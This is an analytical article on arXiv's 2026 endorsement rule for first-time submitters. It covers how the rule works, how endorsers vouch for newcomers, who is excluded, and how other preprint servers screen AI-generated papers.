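Papers written with AI can still have value, and some of the research described here is AI-assisted. Huang and colleagues state that Claude polished most of their paper and translated some passages from Chinese. Contaldi had an AI agent write the first draft of his analysis of arXiv's records. A detector might well flag both papers, but neither is the kind of submission that worried Ginsparg. A hallucinated reference is a worse sign, though a paper with one false reference among 30 may still contain a sound result.

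None of these studies shows how much of the bad material comes from people posting in a field for the first time, though several compare authors by experience. Elazar and Antoniak, who judged seniority by citation record, found that Pangram flagged abstracts by 11% of junior authors and 7% of senior ones. They warn against relying on this, since nine of the 20 author profiles they checked were wrong, mostly because the database had merged a junior researcher with a senior one of the same name. Liang et al. (2025), who used word frequencies, found more LLM text in papers whose first authors post preprints often, and those authors are not newcomers. Contaldi's figures for mathematics do suggest that more people are posting. Between September 2025 and September 2026, two-thirds of the growth in papers came from a larger number of distinct authors, but someone missing from one September's list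 may have been posting for years.

Zhao and colleagues counted the pre-2023 papers by the last-named author on each arXiv paper with hallucinated references. These authors had 62% fewer than last-named authors on comparable papers, and were much more likely to have none. That fits Ginsparg's account of a surge from new submitters. By 2025, however, these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group, so many of them had presumably posted on arXiv several times by then and were no longer newcomers.

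## What the rule of 21 January 2026 requires

Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has automatically endorsed newcomers only if they have an institutional email on their account and have claimed a paper that arXiv has already accepted in the endorsement domain where they want to submit. Other newcomers need a personal endorsement from an established author in that domain.

The rule applies to people who want to submit in a field where they have no endorsement yet. Authors who already had one kept it, so a retired professor who has lost her university address can still post in her old field. So can people who were endorsed by mistake under the old email check, such as a graduate who used an alumni address to post one empty paper in 2025. arXiv can revoke the graduate's endorsement if someone notices that he has broken its policies.

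arXiv's staff cannot waive the requirement. In the *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher who had asked for an accommodation because of a disability reports that arXiv's support team answered "we cannot make exceptions". That exchange ran from 11 to 16 January, so it ended five days before the rule reached every field. People without an institutional address already depended on finding an endorser.

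### Mathematics first

arXiv introduced the new conditions in mathematics on 10 December 2025 and extended them to all other fields six weeks later. During those weeks a new mathematician with a university address needed a claimed paper or an endorser, while a new physicist with the same kind of address usually needed neither.

On its *Math Endorsement* page, arXiv explains that endorsement verifies that contributors "belong to the scientific community", in a way that is fair and can keep up with arXiv's growth. This explanation does not mention AI, but Wijers did when he described the fraudulent submissions that led to the rule. Concerns about AI and about who belongs to the community are closely related, because chatbots had made it harder to recognise outsiders by their writing.

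arXiv may have started with mathematics because the field has long attracted amateur proofs of famous problems, and LLMs make such proofs easier to write up. The choice is still slightly surprising, since mathematics had the smallest share of AI text among the four fields that Elazar and Antoniak compared. However, their figures cover only accepted papers, so they leave out the amateur proofs that moderators turn away.

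Six weeks was too short to learn much about the rule's effect on bad papers. The period included Christmas and New Year, and someone who failed to get an endorsement in December could have found an endorser in January. arXiv could have learned whether the new procedure worked, for example whether it produced too many support requests to handle. Its decision to extend the rule suggests that it had no serious problems of that kind, but not that fewer bad papers arrived. Outsiders cannot easily check, because arXiv keeps individual endorsements private.

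### How a newcomer can already have a paper

A first-time submitter may already have the required earlier paper as a co-author, because only the person who uploads a paper needs an endorsement. Many researchers have their names on several arXiv papers before they upload one themselves.

A co-author still has to claim the paper, because arXiv can't tell from a name in an author list which account belongs to that person. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher in statistics wrote a paper with her former supervisor, and he uploaded it. arXiv lists the paper under his account but not hers. Each paper has a password, and if he gives it to her, she can claim the paper immediately. If she can't get it, she can ask arXiv to register her as an author. Once the paper is on her account and she has added her university address, she may get automatic endorsement in statistics and upload her next paper herself.

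Some first-time submitters therefore don't need anyone to vouch for them, although short summaries of the rule often say that all of them do. On its *Math Endorsement* page, arXiv describes the automatic route but states a few lines later, without qualification, that authors submitting to a category for the first time must get an endorsement from an established author. A co-author of an old paper who read only the later sentence might ask strangers for an endorsement when claiming that paper would have been enough.

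arXiv says an account that meets both conditions "may" receive automatic endorsement, so meeting them does not guarantee it. If a user needs an endorsement, arXiv asks for one when they start a submission and choose a category. arXiv also still encourages newcomers to add an institutional email to speed up the process. That is still good advice for someone with a paper to claim, but for someone who has no paper to claim, the address no longer replaces an endorser.

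Even the automatic route usually depends on another person, because someone with permission to submit in that field uploaded the earlier paper and listed the newcomer as an author. A moderator then allowed the paper onto arXiv. An email address was not evidence of any of this, and it seldom indicated its holder's field.

The difference this makes depends on how a field publishes. An experimental physicist in a large collaboration may have co-authored dozens of papers before uploading one, and can claim any of them. Mathematicians often work alone or in pairs, and a student who writes her first paper alone has no earlier paper to claim. So mathematics was probably one of the harder fields to impose the rule on, and in fields with long author lists arXiv could expect a smaller share of newcomers to need an endorser.

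### Where a claimed paper counts

A claimed paper counts toward endorsement only in its own endorsement domain. Most of arXiv's large subject areas are single domains, including mathematics, condensed matter, quantitative biology and theoretical high-energy physics. A researcher who moves from superconductors to soft materials stays within condensed matter and needs no new endorsement.

The exception is the subject area that arXiv calls "physics", which collects topics that have no large area of their own. Each topic there is a separate domain, so someone endorsed in accelerator physics who writes a paper on medical physics, perhaps about using an accelerator to treat tumours, counts as a newcomer again. The two subjects may be no further apart than superconductors and soft materials, which share a domain.

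arXiv's own language can mislead here too, because it often writes that authors need an endorsement for each new "category". A mathematician might conclude that she needs one for number theory and another for geometry. In fact both belong to the mathematics domain, and one endorsement covers them.

These boundaries used to matter little to people at universities, because the same email address could qualify them to submit in one domain after another. Now an experienced scientist who submits in a new domain may have to ask a stranger for an endorsement. An author whose paper falls near a boundary might be tempted to submit it in the domain where he is already endorsed, although arXiv can reclassify it.

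### Five cases

The table compares what five people could expect before and after the rule. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025 for mathematics and on 21 January 2026 for all other subjects.

| Person | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student with a university address and no papers | Usually automatic endorsement | Needs a personal endorsement |
| University researcher who co-wrote a paper in the field but has never uploaded one | Usually automatic endorsement | May get automatic endorsement after claiming the paper |
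| Computer scientist at a university, submitting to mathematics for the first time | Usually automatic endorsement | Needs a personal endorsement in mathematics, unless she has a mathematics paper to claim |
| Company researcher without an institutional address | Usually needed a personal endorsement | Needs a personal endorsement, even with a claimed paper in the field |
| Unaffiliated author who already has an endorsement in the field | Could submit | Can still submit |

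The rule extends the endorsement requirement to newcomers with university email addresses. The doctoral student and the computer scientist could previously have used their addresses to qualify, but now they need an endorser. The formal position of the company researcher and the unaffiliated author is much the same as before, because people outside universities mostly needed an endorser already.

The doctoral student may not need an endorsement for her first paper. If she wrote it with her adviser, he can upload it under his account. She can then claim authorship of it, and this and her university address may qualify her automatically when she submits a paper of her own. The rule affects her immediately only if she wrote the first paper alone or her co-authors have no endorsement either.

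Even a hundred papers in computer science do not count toward a computer scientist's endorsement in mathematics. This seems harsh for a professor whose work on algorithms has led her to a theorem about graphs, though she probably knows a mathematician who could endorse her. The restriction makes more sense for the people Morrisett described, who mean well but are working far from their own field. An endorser in mathematics can often tell them from the professor, which arXiv could not do from a university email address.

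The company researcher's case depends on what arXiv counts as an institutional email. arXiv has described the automatic route as open to known research facilities as well as universities, so a scientist at a large industrial laboratory may have an address that qualifies, but an employee of a small start-up probably does not. On *Math Endorsement*, arXiv tells people who have claimed papers but no institutional address to change to one, which they cannot do if their employer is unable to provide it. Such a person may have a better publication record in the field than many students and still need an endorser.

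By April 2026, three months after the change, arXiv had not updated all of its instructions. Its general help text still said that authors from known institutions got automatic endorsement in most cases. A student who relied on that advice would have discovered the new requirement only when she tried to submit.

### What arXiv still does not check

arXiv does not ask newcomers for an identity document. The institutional email shows that someone controls a mailbox, and the claimed paper connects the account to a name in an author list. Neither proves who is at the keyboard, or that the person contributed anything to the paper. A colleague willing to add a name to an author list as a favour could give a newcomer one of the two things needed for automatic endorsement, and arXiv would have no simple way to tell.

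Some endorsers have added their own checks. Martin Monperrus, who says generative AI has increased the number of requests he receives, vouches for a stranger only after a three-step procedure. It starts with a LinkedIn profile on which LinkedIn has verified the person's identity. Other endorsers may not require any of this. The automatic route involves no endorser, so nobody makes even an informal check.

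Endorsement also does not test whether AI wrote the paper. Automatic endorsement cannot, because arXiv's system decides from account data and does not consider the new manuscript. A postdoctoral researcher could qualify through a paper that her supervisor uploaded two years ago, and her endorsement would still be valid if she then submitted a paper written by a chatbot.

A test for AI text would also not match arXiv's policy, which, as Boboris notes, permits authors to use AI as a tool to support their research. Someone who has Claude correct their English is within the rules, but classifiers often mistake such polishing for generated text. The endorsement rule avoids this problem because it is based on the person's connection to the field. However, it stops some newcomers who wrote every word themselves and lets through some who did not.

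A newcomer's paper still has to pass moderation, whichever route to endorsement they take. But moderators and endorsers mainly try to screen out people who do not understand the subject. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that he also expects AI to bring many papers "that are correct but that nobody cares about". A competent researcher with a university address and an earlier paper to claim could produce many such papers, and the rule would give arXiv no reason to refuse them endorsement.

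## How one researcher vouches for another

arXiv provides the form and some rules for a personal endorsement, but the newcomer must find an endorser, who decides whether to endorse them.

### From request to vote

The newcomer starts a submission and chooses a category. If she needs an endorsement, arXiv emails her a request with a link and a six-character code. She has to forward that email to someone who can endorse in the field.

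Osterbye (2026) posted one of these emails to a mailing list for users of Pharo, a programming language, a month after the new rule took effect. The email contains his name, the category he chose (computation and language), and an invitation to endorse him. It includes nothing about his work or career, so an endorser knows only what the newcomer adds. Osterbye attached his first paper and told readers which page to look at.

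*Math Endorsement* recommends that newcomers look for an endorser by starting with the recent arXiv papers their own paper cites. A link at the bottom of each abstract page, "Which of these authors are endorsers?", shows which authors, if any, can endorse. The abstract page also gives the email address of whoever uploaded the paper, but the newcomer has to find any other author's address elsewhere. arXiv's support team will not suggest names. It told the independent researcher behind the *Open Letter* that it keeps no list of potential endorsers beyond what the site shows.

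To vote for or against a newcomer, an endorser enters the code on a form, where they can also add a comment. arXiv asks endorsers who decide against a newcomer to say so on the form, and records this as a negative vote. Leaving the form blank or deleting the email counts as abstaining, even if the endorser thinks the paper is nonsense.

One positive vote is enough to endorse a newcomer. Under arXiv's earlier instructions, positive votes also had to outnumber negative ones, so a newcomer with one of each would have needed a second supporter. The current instructions include only the requirement for one positive vote, so it is unclear how much a negative vote still counts.

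Only arXiv's administrators can see the votes and comments. A newcomer who asked one person for an endorsement and then finds that she can submit will guess who endorsed her. If she still can't submit, she won't know whether that person refused or never read her email.

arXiv can later revoke her endorsement if she breaks its policies. It can also suspend the endorser's ability to vouch for anyone else, which is a separate measure.

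### Who may endorse

arXiv's system gives endorser status automatically to authors with enough recent papers in a field. According to *How do I become an endorser?*, a page from arXiv's user support, the number is typically between two and five, depending on the subject. Staff cannot grant the status on request, and it makes no difference whether the author is eminent or edits a journal. Endorsers must also hold an endorsement in the field themselves.

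Only papers that first appeared on arXiv between three months and five years ago count. On 1 March 2026, that meant papers from 1 March 2021 to 1 December 2025. Suppose a researcher in a field that requires two papers had posted in January 2021, June 2023 and January 2026. She could not endorse anyone that day, because only her 2023 paper counted. By the end of April, her January 2026 paper would have counted too, giving her the two she needed.

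The five-year limit is meant to exclude people who have stopped using arXiv, for example because they left academia. They may also have lost touch with current work, which an endorser has to recognise. The three-month limit spares new authors from receiving requests as soon as they start posting. It probably also stops someone who gets a few empty papers past the moderators from vouching for friends the next day, and gives readers time to complain. arXiv says it sets the required number of papers so that any scientist who has been active in a field for a few years should qualify. This requirement presumably also excludes people who have posted in the field only once.

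These thresholds are low. In a field that requires two papers, a newcomer who is endorsed in January and posts two papers that month could endorse others in April. If those newcomers also post two papers that month, they could endorse others in July. One careless endorsement could therefore lead to several more within a year. This is a possibility under the rules, not a reported case.

A paper counts toward a researcher's eligibility to endorse only if arXiv has registered the researcher as one of its authors. Some professors have their students upload joint papers, and at some institutes an administrative assistant uploads everything for a department, as arXiv explains in *Why isn't a Person "Registered as an Author?"*. A professor may therefore have dozens of papers on arXiv and still be unable to endorse until he claims authorship of enough recent ones. This probably matters more than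 it did before 2026, because students who could once rely on a university email address now ask their advisers to endorse them.

### What the endorser has to judge

An endorser need only know the newcomer or see the paper. An adviser may therefore endorse a student without opening the manuscript, and a stranger may endorse the author after looking at it. Either should refuse if the author does not know the basic facts of the field or if the work is unconnected to current research.

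arXiv also asks endorsers to keep a manuscript confidential, as they would when refereeing for a journal, and to endorse only people who are submitting their own work. An endorser who feels uncomfortable for any reason should tell the newcomer to ask someone else.

In 2018, a researcher asked the developers' mailing list of PETSc, a software library for scientific computing, whether anyone could endorse him in numerical analysis. Mitchell (2018) said he would be happy to, but first asked for the preprint so that he could do "arxiv due-diligence", as arXiv intends endorsers to do.

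LLMs have made a quick look at a paper less informative. Endorsers do not have to check the argument, so one who does exactly what arXiv asks could still approve a fluent but empty paper. Knowing the author is better protection, because a supervisor who has watched a student work on a problem for two years has good evidence that the paper is hers, however polished the prose is.

### More requests than arXiv planned for

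arXiv once told endorsers that a typical one would be asked about one person a year. A member of Physics Forums, a discussion site, quoted that guidance in a thread started by White_Wolf, who complained that endorsers in general relativity did not answer emails.

A physicist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand now receives three to five emails a week from independent researchers, according to the physicist's *Note for independent researchers*. Some of the senders want an opinion on a theory rather than an endorsement. Cosmology and fundamental physics attract many amateurs, so most endorsers probably get far fewer emails. The physicist says the situation has worsened since LLMs began producing articles that look convincing to non-experts.

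The Canterbury physicist also applies a stricter test than arXiv's. Authors must understand the standards of good journals in gravitation, particle physics and cosmology. The physicist thinks this takes research at master's level or above, after courses in subjects such as general relativity and quantum field theory. Many of the emails come from engineers, who have studied only the physics that engineering requires.

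Other researchers ignore strangers altogether. When White_Wolf objected that only the work should matter, another forum member replied that someone has to read the work to judge it, and that papers by people who know nobody in the field are very poor on average. Suppose that one such paper in 50 is sound and that a first look takes ten minutes. An endorser would then spend more than eight hours finding each sound paper. Both the endorser and the person who wrote the sound paper would have a fair complaint.

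Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, suggests a central or rotating pool of screeners, so that newcomers don't have to ask established authors for private favours. A pool would also spread the work more evenly, but arXiv would have to recruit and organise the screeners. Endorsers now do this work without any organisation.

### Monperrus's three steps

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published his conditions for endorsement in response to the growing number of requests. He asks for a LinkedIn profile, the paper and the intended subject area in one email. He endorses the newcomer only if the request passes his three checks.

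The first is a verified LinkedIn profile. Monperrus says that without one he cannot tell a genuine researcher from a fake account or a bot. This adds an identity check, which arXiv lacks. It helps screen out invented people but not sincere amateurs, because a verified badge does not show that its holder knows any computer science.

For the second check, he skims a complete draft and does not accept a title or abstract instead. arXiv is more lenient, letting newcomers decide whether to share the manuscript and endorsers rely on knowing the author. Asking for the whole paper makes sense now that anyone can generate a good abstract.

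Monperrus then runs the paper through an automated AI review, which checks for basic scientific soundness, clarity and fit with the subject area. This step goes furthest beyond arXiv's requirements, since arXiv does not ask endorsers to assess soundness. He says the review does not replace human peer review. He uses it because reading every paper in depth takes too long and he wants a consistent way to catch papers that are clearly not ready.

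A newcomer could get past the AI review by first running the draft through a similar system and having an LLM fix whatever it criticised. If the system mostly detects unclear writing, the paper would pass with its argument still missing. A system that can assess the argument does more than arXiv requires of its endorsers or moderators. The review also raises a confidentiality concern, because an endorser who sends a manuscript to an outside AI service without asking would be stretching arXiv's rules. Monperrus tells people about the review before they send him anything.

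None of his three checks tests for AI-written text, so a researcher who used an LLM heavily but produced a sound paper could pass them all.

### Where vouching can fail

arXiv tells newcomers that it is inappropriate to email large numbers of endorsers at once, or to keep emailing the same one. But it issues the code before the newcomer has chosen an endorser, so she can send it to as many people as she likes. If each stranger had a 3% chance of saying yes, a newcomer who asked 50 of them would have a 78% chance of at least one endorsement (1 − 0.97^50). The least careful person she asks may therefore decide the outcome. Negative votes could counter this if they still cancel positive ones, but most people who dislike an unsolicited paper probably just ignore it.

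Public appeals are easy to find. Osterbye sent his request to a whole mailing list, though he said openly that he wanted a place for documented experiments at what he called "workspace level". In May 2026 an independent researcher posted an appeal on a forum for AI developers. It still had a blank where the recipient's work should have been named, so the researcher had evidently written it for more than one endorser.

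Such appeals sometimes work. On the forum of a machine-learning contest, one entrant posted his request link and another member replied that he had endorsed him. A third person then asked for the same favour. The endorser may have known the first entrant or read his paper, so this does not prove he was careless. arXiv's moderators later refused all further papers from that year's contest, including those already waiting, even when the author had an endorsement.

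The evidence on payment is much thinner. The Canterbury physicist has been offered money to evaluate theories. On Physics Forums, the user exponent137 asked whether people usually paid endorsers for the time they spent studying an article. Others replied that this would be a bribe and that arXiv would surely act if it found out. Neither account describes anyone selling an endorsement. Researchers could sell endorsements or trade them between groups, and outsiders would find this hard to detect because the votes are private.

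Courtesy co-authorship means listing a colleague who contributed little or nothing to a paper. It could let a newcomer with an institutional email skip finding an endorser, because she could claim the paper and might then qualify automatically. A few more such papers could eventually make her an endorser, because arXiv counts registered papers and does not measure what each author contributed.

arXiv is poorly placed to stop this. In *Authority Records*, it says that it will not adjudicate authorship disputes and refers complaints to the submitting author's institution. It does accept reports of falsified authorship. But in a courtesy arrangement everyone on the paper is content, so nobody involved has a reason to report it. Whether newcomers have used this route since January 2026 is unknown.

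### What an endorser has to lose

arXiv can punish a careless endorser by taking away the right to endorse. Its older guidance, which a member quoted in exponent137's thread, warned that this might happen to anyone who endorsed a person who then made an inappropriate submission. arXiv now reserves the right to suspend endorsers without giving that example.

This is a weak threat for most endorsers because it affects their ability to vouch for others, not their own papers, and someone who receives several requests a week might be glad to lose that ability. arXiv lets endorsers opt out by contacting user support. The threat would matter more to anyone who traded or sold endorsements, but arXiv would first have to discover the arrangement.

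Reputation puts little extra pressure on endorsers, because their colleagues do not learn who vouched for a bad paper. arXiv's administrators do know, and could trace bad papers by several newcomers to the same endorser if they looked. An adviser who endorses her own student has more at stake, because an embarrassing paper reflects on her even if nobody knows she endorsed the student.

exponent137 argued that if arXiv can punish endorsers it should also reward them, since otherwise their criteria would be "outrageous". There is something to this. An endorser gains nothing when a stranger turns out to be good and risks a little when the stranger turns out to be bad, so the safest response to an unknown sender is to ignore the email. The threat of suspension probably makes endorsers more likely to refuse strangers than to read their papers carefully. Monperrus does consider strangers' papers,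 and the reasons he gives are that bad endorsements harm science and that he wants to help genuine researchers who have no endorser.

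## Who the rule keeps out, and what other preprint servers do

The endorsement rule is hardest on newcomers who have a university or hospital email address but no arXiv paper, and who know no one who can endorse them. Before 2026, the email address was usually enough to let them submit. Now they have to persuade a stranger to endorse them, and many endorsers ignore requests from people they don't know.

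### Who bears the cost

Most doctoral students have an adviser who posts on arXiv, so they can get an endorsement with little more than an email. Getting one is harder for a student whose adviser has died, retired or left research. An adviser who last posted six years ago can't endorse anyone, and neither can one who publishes only in journals. Someone who turns a master's thesis into a paper a year after graduating may have no adviser at all.

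Sometimes nobody in a department can endorse. A department of 40 physicists will have somebody with enough recent arXiv papers, but a teaching college with three mathematicians who each publish every few years perhaps won't. A post on DEV Community, a site for software developers, describes the old arXiv as a place where a doctoral student in Lagos and a DeepMind researcher could both upload papers. The student may have no colleagues who can endorse, while the researcher has plenty.

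Morrisett told Jones that people have always accused arXiv of being "very western, American centric". Early in 2026 arXiv also began requiring a full English version of every paper, so some newcomers abroad now face two new requirements.

The new rule inconveniences established scientists who change fields, but they have a publication record to show and usually know someone who knows an endorser. A hospital doctor with a first paper on medical physics is less likely to have either. The rule keeps out doctors with something to report as well as hospital staff who have never done research, both of whom the old email check admitted.

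Most unaffiliated researchers already needed an endorser, but they now compete with newcomers from universities for endorsers' time. An endorser with time for one request in four will probably pick the student from a department they have heard of. The Hacker News commenter mindcrime supported the change but still found it "very distressing" to think how much harder a first submission would become for independent researchers.

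No one has published a count of how many people in any of these groups have looked for an endorser and failed. Morrisett said in May 2026 that arXiv had received "a handful of complaints" and that the community seemed to have accepted the rule. This is weak evidence that the rule does little harm, because most of the community already had endorsements and a newcomer who gives up has little reason to complain to arXiv. In the same interview, Morrisett said that arXiv lacks the analytic tools to say much about its users.

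A psychology preprint server declined a paper by Julia Romano, a counsellor in West Virginia, because she had no publication record. In *The Guild and the Gap* (2026), Romano writes that such a rejection "does not appear in any dataset". An author who never finds an endorser leaves even less trace, because no moderator sees the paper.

arXiv could find out more than it has published. It issues a code for every endorsement request and records the votes, so it could report what share of requests succeed, broken down by country or type of email address. The failures would include the hopeless cases that the rule exists to stop, so someone would also have to read a sample of the papers.

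*Does it feel like a scientific paper?*, a study of how preprint servers vet submissions, drew on interviews with 14 representatives of 13 servers, according to a review on PREreview. According to its abstract, knowledge of how vetting affects openness and diversity is limited. The Publication Plan's *What does the future hold for preprints?* (2025) reported the researchers' warning that stricter moderation might exclude disadvantaged authors, including people early in their careers. The warning is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how many authors servers had excluded.

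### Contacts and merit

The most common complaint about endorsement is that it favors people with contacts. A newcomer who works with an endorser has an easier time than one with an equally good paper who has to email strangers.

arXiv concedes that its system may be imperfect. It answers that people without an endorsement can still post a paper on their own website or send it to a journal. It also says that endorsement is not peer review, so failing to get one is no verdict on the work.

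Authors can publish elsewhere, but the alternatives are worse. A personal website doesn't reach the researchers who read arXiv's nightly email, and a journal may take months. Journal articles also don't qualify an author for automatic endorsement, which requires a paper on arXiv itself. An author published in good journals could therefore still need an endorser, though the articles would make one easier to find.

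If endorsement doesn't measure quality, arXiv can't claim that the people the rule stops wrote worse papers, so it has to argue that people who know a field usually know somebody in it. That is probably true, because most people learn research from a researcher. But some don't, and they can do little except email strangers to ask for an endorsement.

In 2022, when the looser email check was still in force, Sigurðsson told Scientific American that arXiv was "sort of limping along with" endorsement "because it's better than nothing".

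Some critics would let nearly everyone post. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, the cognitive scientist Ulrike Hahn describes an email in which arXiv rejected her submission for lacking "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". Moderators, not endorsers, made that decision, but her objection applies to both. She argues that other researchers should judge originality and substance publicly, after a paper appears, and that preprints exist to make this possible.

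Checking papers after they are posted requires readers with enough time. Researchers were quick to scrutinize the room-temperature superconductivity paper, but few will closely examine an obscure paper by an unknown author when some 40,000 others arrive in the same month. Morrisett told Jones that arXiv doesn't want to judge disputes, but also doesn't want to "flood the world with a bunch of bogus papers".

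A commenter on Romano's essay suggested a compromise in which a server would post almost everything and attach a "trust profile" to each paper. The profile would show whether the author had a verified identity, an affiliation or earlier publications, so that readers could decide how sceptical to be. Many would probably skip papers with an empty profile, but an outsider's paper would still be public and citable, whereas an unendorsed author cannot post on arXiv.

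### A request for an exception

In January 2026 an independent researcher wrote to arXiv's support team to object to the endorsement requirement. In April the researcher published an open letter about it on Zenodo, a repository for work from any field, run by the physics laboratory CERN. The letter includes all five messages of the exchange word for word, but gives only the researcher's interpretation.

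The researcher asked arXiv six questions about how it governs endorsement, and argued that a rule that treats everyone alike can still disproportionately harm a protected group, which US law calls disparate impact. The researcher then disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions and closed the ticket.

According to the researcher, arXiv had a legal duty to discuss alternatives. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and Cornell, which ran arXiv at the time, receives such money. arXiv left Cornell on 1 July 2026, so the same argument would now probably depend on whether arXiv itself receives federal money.

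Whatever the law requires, finding an endorser can mean approaching one stranger after another, which some disabilities make much harder. arXiv could help without lowering its standard, for example by having staff forward requests to suitable endorsers.

The researcher's more ambitious proposal was to let a newcomer without an endorser submit a paper that would stay frozen, or have provisional status, while someone at arXiv with the authority to decide reviewed it. The researcher says arXiv never responded.

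This would transfer work from endorsers, whom arXiv doesn't organise, to moderators and staff, who are already short of time. The amount of work depends on how many people would use the route. A moderator at SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, commented on Romano's essay that a typical half-day shift covers 40 papers. If the shift lasts four hours, that is six minutes a paper, and a thousand provisional submissions would take 100 hours. arXiv could probably handle a thousand a month. But chatbots already recommend registering with an institutional email, and they would presumably start recommending the provisional route too.

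### Judging the person or the paper

arXiv requires endorsement, so it judges newcomers partly by their connections before it looks at their papers. The main argument for requiring endorsement is that LLMs have made empty papers hard to spot at a glance. Wijers expects fake papers to become impossible to tell from real ones as LLMs improve.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July 2026 that screening tools have a "short useful lifetime", because AI systems change and users adapt to whatever arXiv does. SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026) warns that LLMs will probably be trained on the policy itself and then produce papers that follow it to the letter. A history in a research field is harder to fake, since it takes years and the cooperation of other people.

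Kyle Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, sees this as part of a general pattern. When a manuscript took months to write, its author usually knew its weak points and could answer questions about it. AI has made manuscripts easy to produce, and he suggests that where checking them is impractical, people go back to trusting authors' names and track records.

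SocArXiv's experience gives this some support. It welcomes independent scholars, but found that a disproportionate share of its spam, AI-generated text and other non-research came from them. Romano writes that practitioners and independent scholars "are not the populations producing fraudulent research", which is hard to reconcile with SocArXiv's finding. Both could be partly right. The term "independent scholar" covers both a counsellor with three master's degrees and someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that he has unified physics, and an affiliation check can't tell them apart.

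The endorsement rule also does not stop bad work by established academics, who usually have an arXiv endorsement already. The SocArXiv moderator sometimes rejects apparent AI slop from such academics and reports that they "get especially angry".

Wijers's prediction could mean two things. LLMs may write empty papers that look sound, in which case it helps to know that the author understands the subject. They may also help outsiders write papers that are sound, in which case turning those outsiders away loses real results. Better LLMs should produce more of both kinds of paper. So as papers get harder to judge by reading them, the argument for checking authors grows stronger, but the check also shuts out more good papers.

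AI can also give outsiders the help that people at universities get from colleagues, such as finding relevant literature, criticising a draft and correcting the English. Romano drafted her essay with Claude and says that the argument and the clinical judgment are her own. As Singh noted, new ideas can come from outside academia.

Some mathematical results can be checked without considering who wrote them. Saunders notes that checking has become easier mostly where a machine can test a claim against something definite, as it can with formal proofs. An author can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant then confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether the file came from a professor, an amateur or an AI system. Someone still has to read the final statement and its definitions, because the program might have confirmed a weaker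 theorem than the one in the abstract, but this takes far less time than following the whole argument.

arXiv could accept a machine-checked proof in place of an endorser. This would suit the field where it first introduced the rule, and would answer the complaint about contacts for any author able to produce one. An amateur with a false proof of a famous conjecture would fail at the computer, and no mathematician would have to explain why.

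Such a route would test only for correctness, and arXiv's readers want more than that. Sigurðsson expects AI to produce many correct papers of no interest, and a proof assistant would pass all of them, though arXiv's monthly cap would limit how many one person could send. He also told CERN Courier that in theoretical work it may matter more to be interesting than to be correct, and that many breakthrough papers had flaws that others later fixed. A formal check would reject a flawed but important idea. It also wouldn't help an astronomer with new observations or a computer scientist with an experiment, because a proof assistant can't confirm that the data are real.

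### What other servers check

Other preprint servers have faced the same rise in AI-written submissions, and most have not copied arXiv's system of vouching.

The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, took the most drastic step when it stopped accepting new papers on the general server of its OSF Preprints service on 25 August 2025. The server had accepted papers from almost any subject. *Suspension of Submissions to Generalist Preprint Server for Review and Next Steps* (Center for Open Science, 2025) gave a growing number of suspicious or low-quality submissions as one reason. The organisation suspected that the server's broad acceptance rules made it an attractive target. It had begun moderating the server only in 2024, and its staff could not cover every field of research.

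In October it extended the closure indefinitely. The Center for Open Science's *Update on the Future of OSF Preprints* (2025) explained that many subjects by then had their own servers with stronger moderation. Fourteen of these servers still run on the Center's platform. The closure applies to professors and amateurs alike, but it also removes one place where an author without an arXiv endorsement could have posted a paper.

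PsyArXiv, the psychology server on that platform, used to check papers after posting them. Since 19 August 2025, a moderator has had to approve each paper before it appears, which PsyArXiv expects will normally take one to three days. This slightly delays every author but doesn't by itself favour those with contacts.

But PsyArXiv's moderators also look at who the author is. In the summer of 2026 Romano submitted a questionnaire for screening women after childbirth, with a review of existing ones. The moderator replied that submissions "in this format" required a look at the author's past publications, found no relevant peer-reviewed ones and declined the paper in a final decision. An endorser might have helped Romano, since she could have shown one her clinical work. PsyArXiv didn't offer endorsement, so in her case it was stricter than arXiv.

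Romano then sent the same paper to SocArXiv, which accepted it. She concluded that a server can choose to evaluate the work instead of the author's pedigree. A SocArXiv moderator, who thought they had probably handled the paper, corrected this in a comment, explaining that they check credentials as well as skim the text, and give an unknown author much more scrutiny than an established academic. Both servers therefore considered her record, but PsyArXiv would not host the paper because she lacked one, while SocArXiv read it more closely.

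The closer reading is hard on the people who do it. The moderator described burning out on AI slop and said that colleagues often quit. The person who runs SocArXiv said that PsyArXiv's policy had probably stopped more papers "to good effect" on the day it stopped Romano's.

SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* requires the submitting author to have a public ORCID profile under the same name as on the paper, but newcomers don't need to find someone to endorse them. ORCID is a free service that gives each researcher a number that stays the same when they change their name or employer. SocArXiv bans pseudonyms, gives a reason for each rejection and lets authors appeal. It accepts papers in seven languages, including Portuguese and Swedish.

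An ORCID profile proves little by itself, because anyone can register and SocArXiv doesn't require proof of an employer or a confirmed email address on the profile. SocArXiv regards the step as an obstacle for scammers, not as foolproof identification. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *The infrastructure of integrity* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which authors would sign in through ORCID when they submit and servers would combine this with a registry that gives identifiers to more than 116,000 research organisations. This would make false claims of authorship or affiliation easier to detect.

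Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that unaffiliated submitters have listed entire research collaborations as authors without telling them. arXiv would catch this if it asked each listed author to confirm through ORCID, although confirming thousands of names on a genuine particle physics paper would be tedious. Reliable identification would also make it harder for a suspended author to return under a new account.

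Identity checks would not replace endorsement, because they don't establish expertise. They would stop an invented author but not a sincere amateur using their real name. Endorsement can stop the amateur, but it also stops some competent people who don't know an endorser. STM, the journal publishers' trade association, proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025, according to LibLynx's *Moving from identifier to identity for researchers*. Romano quotes Tim Lloyd, who supports stronger verification, as warning that "we risk replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem". He wants several ways to establish trust, so that people without an institution have an equivalent option.

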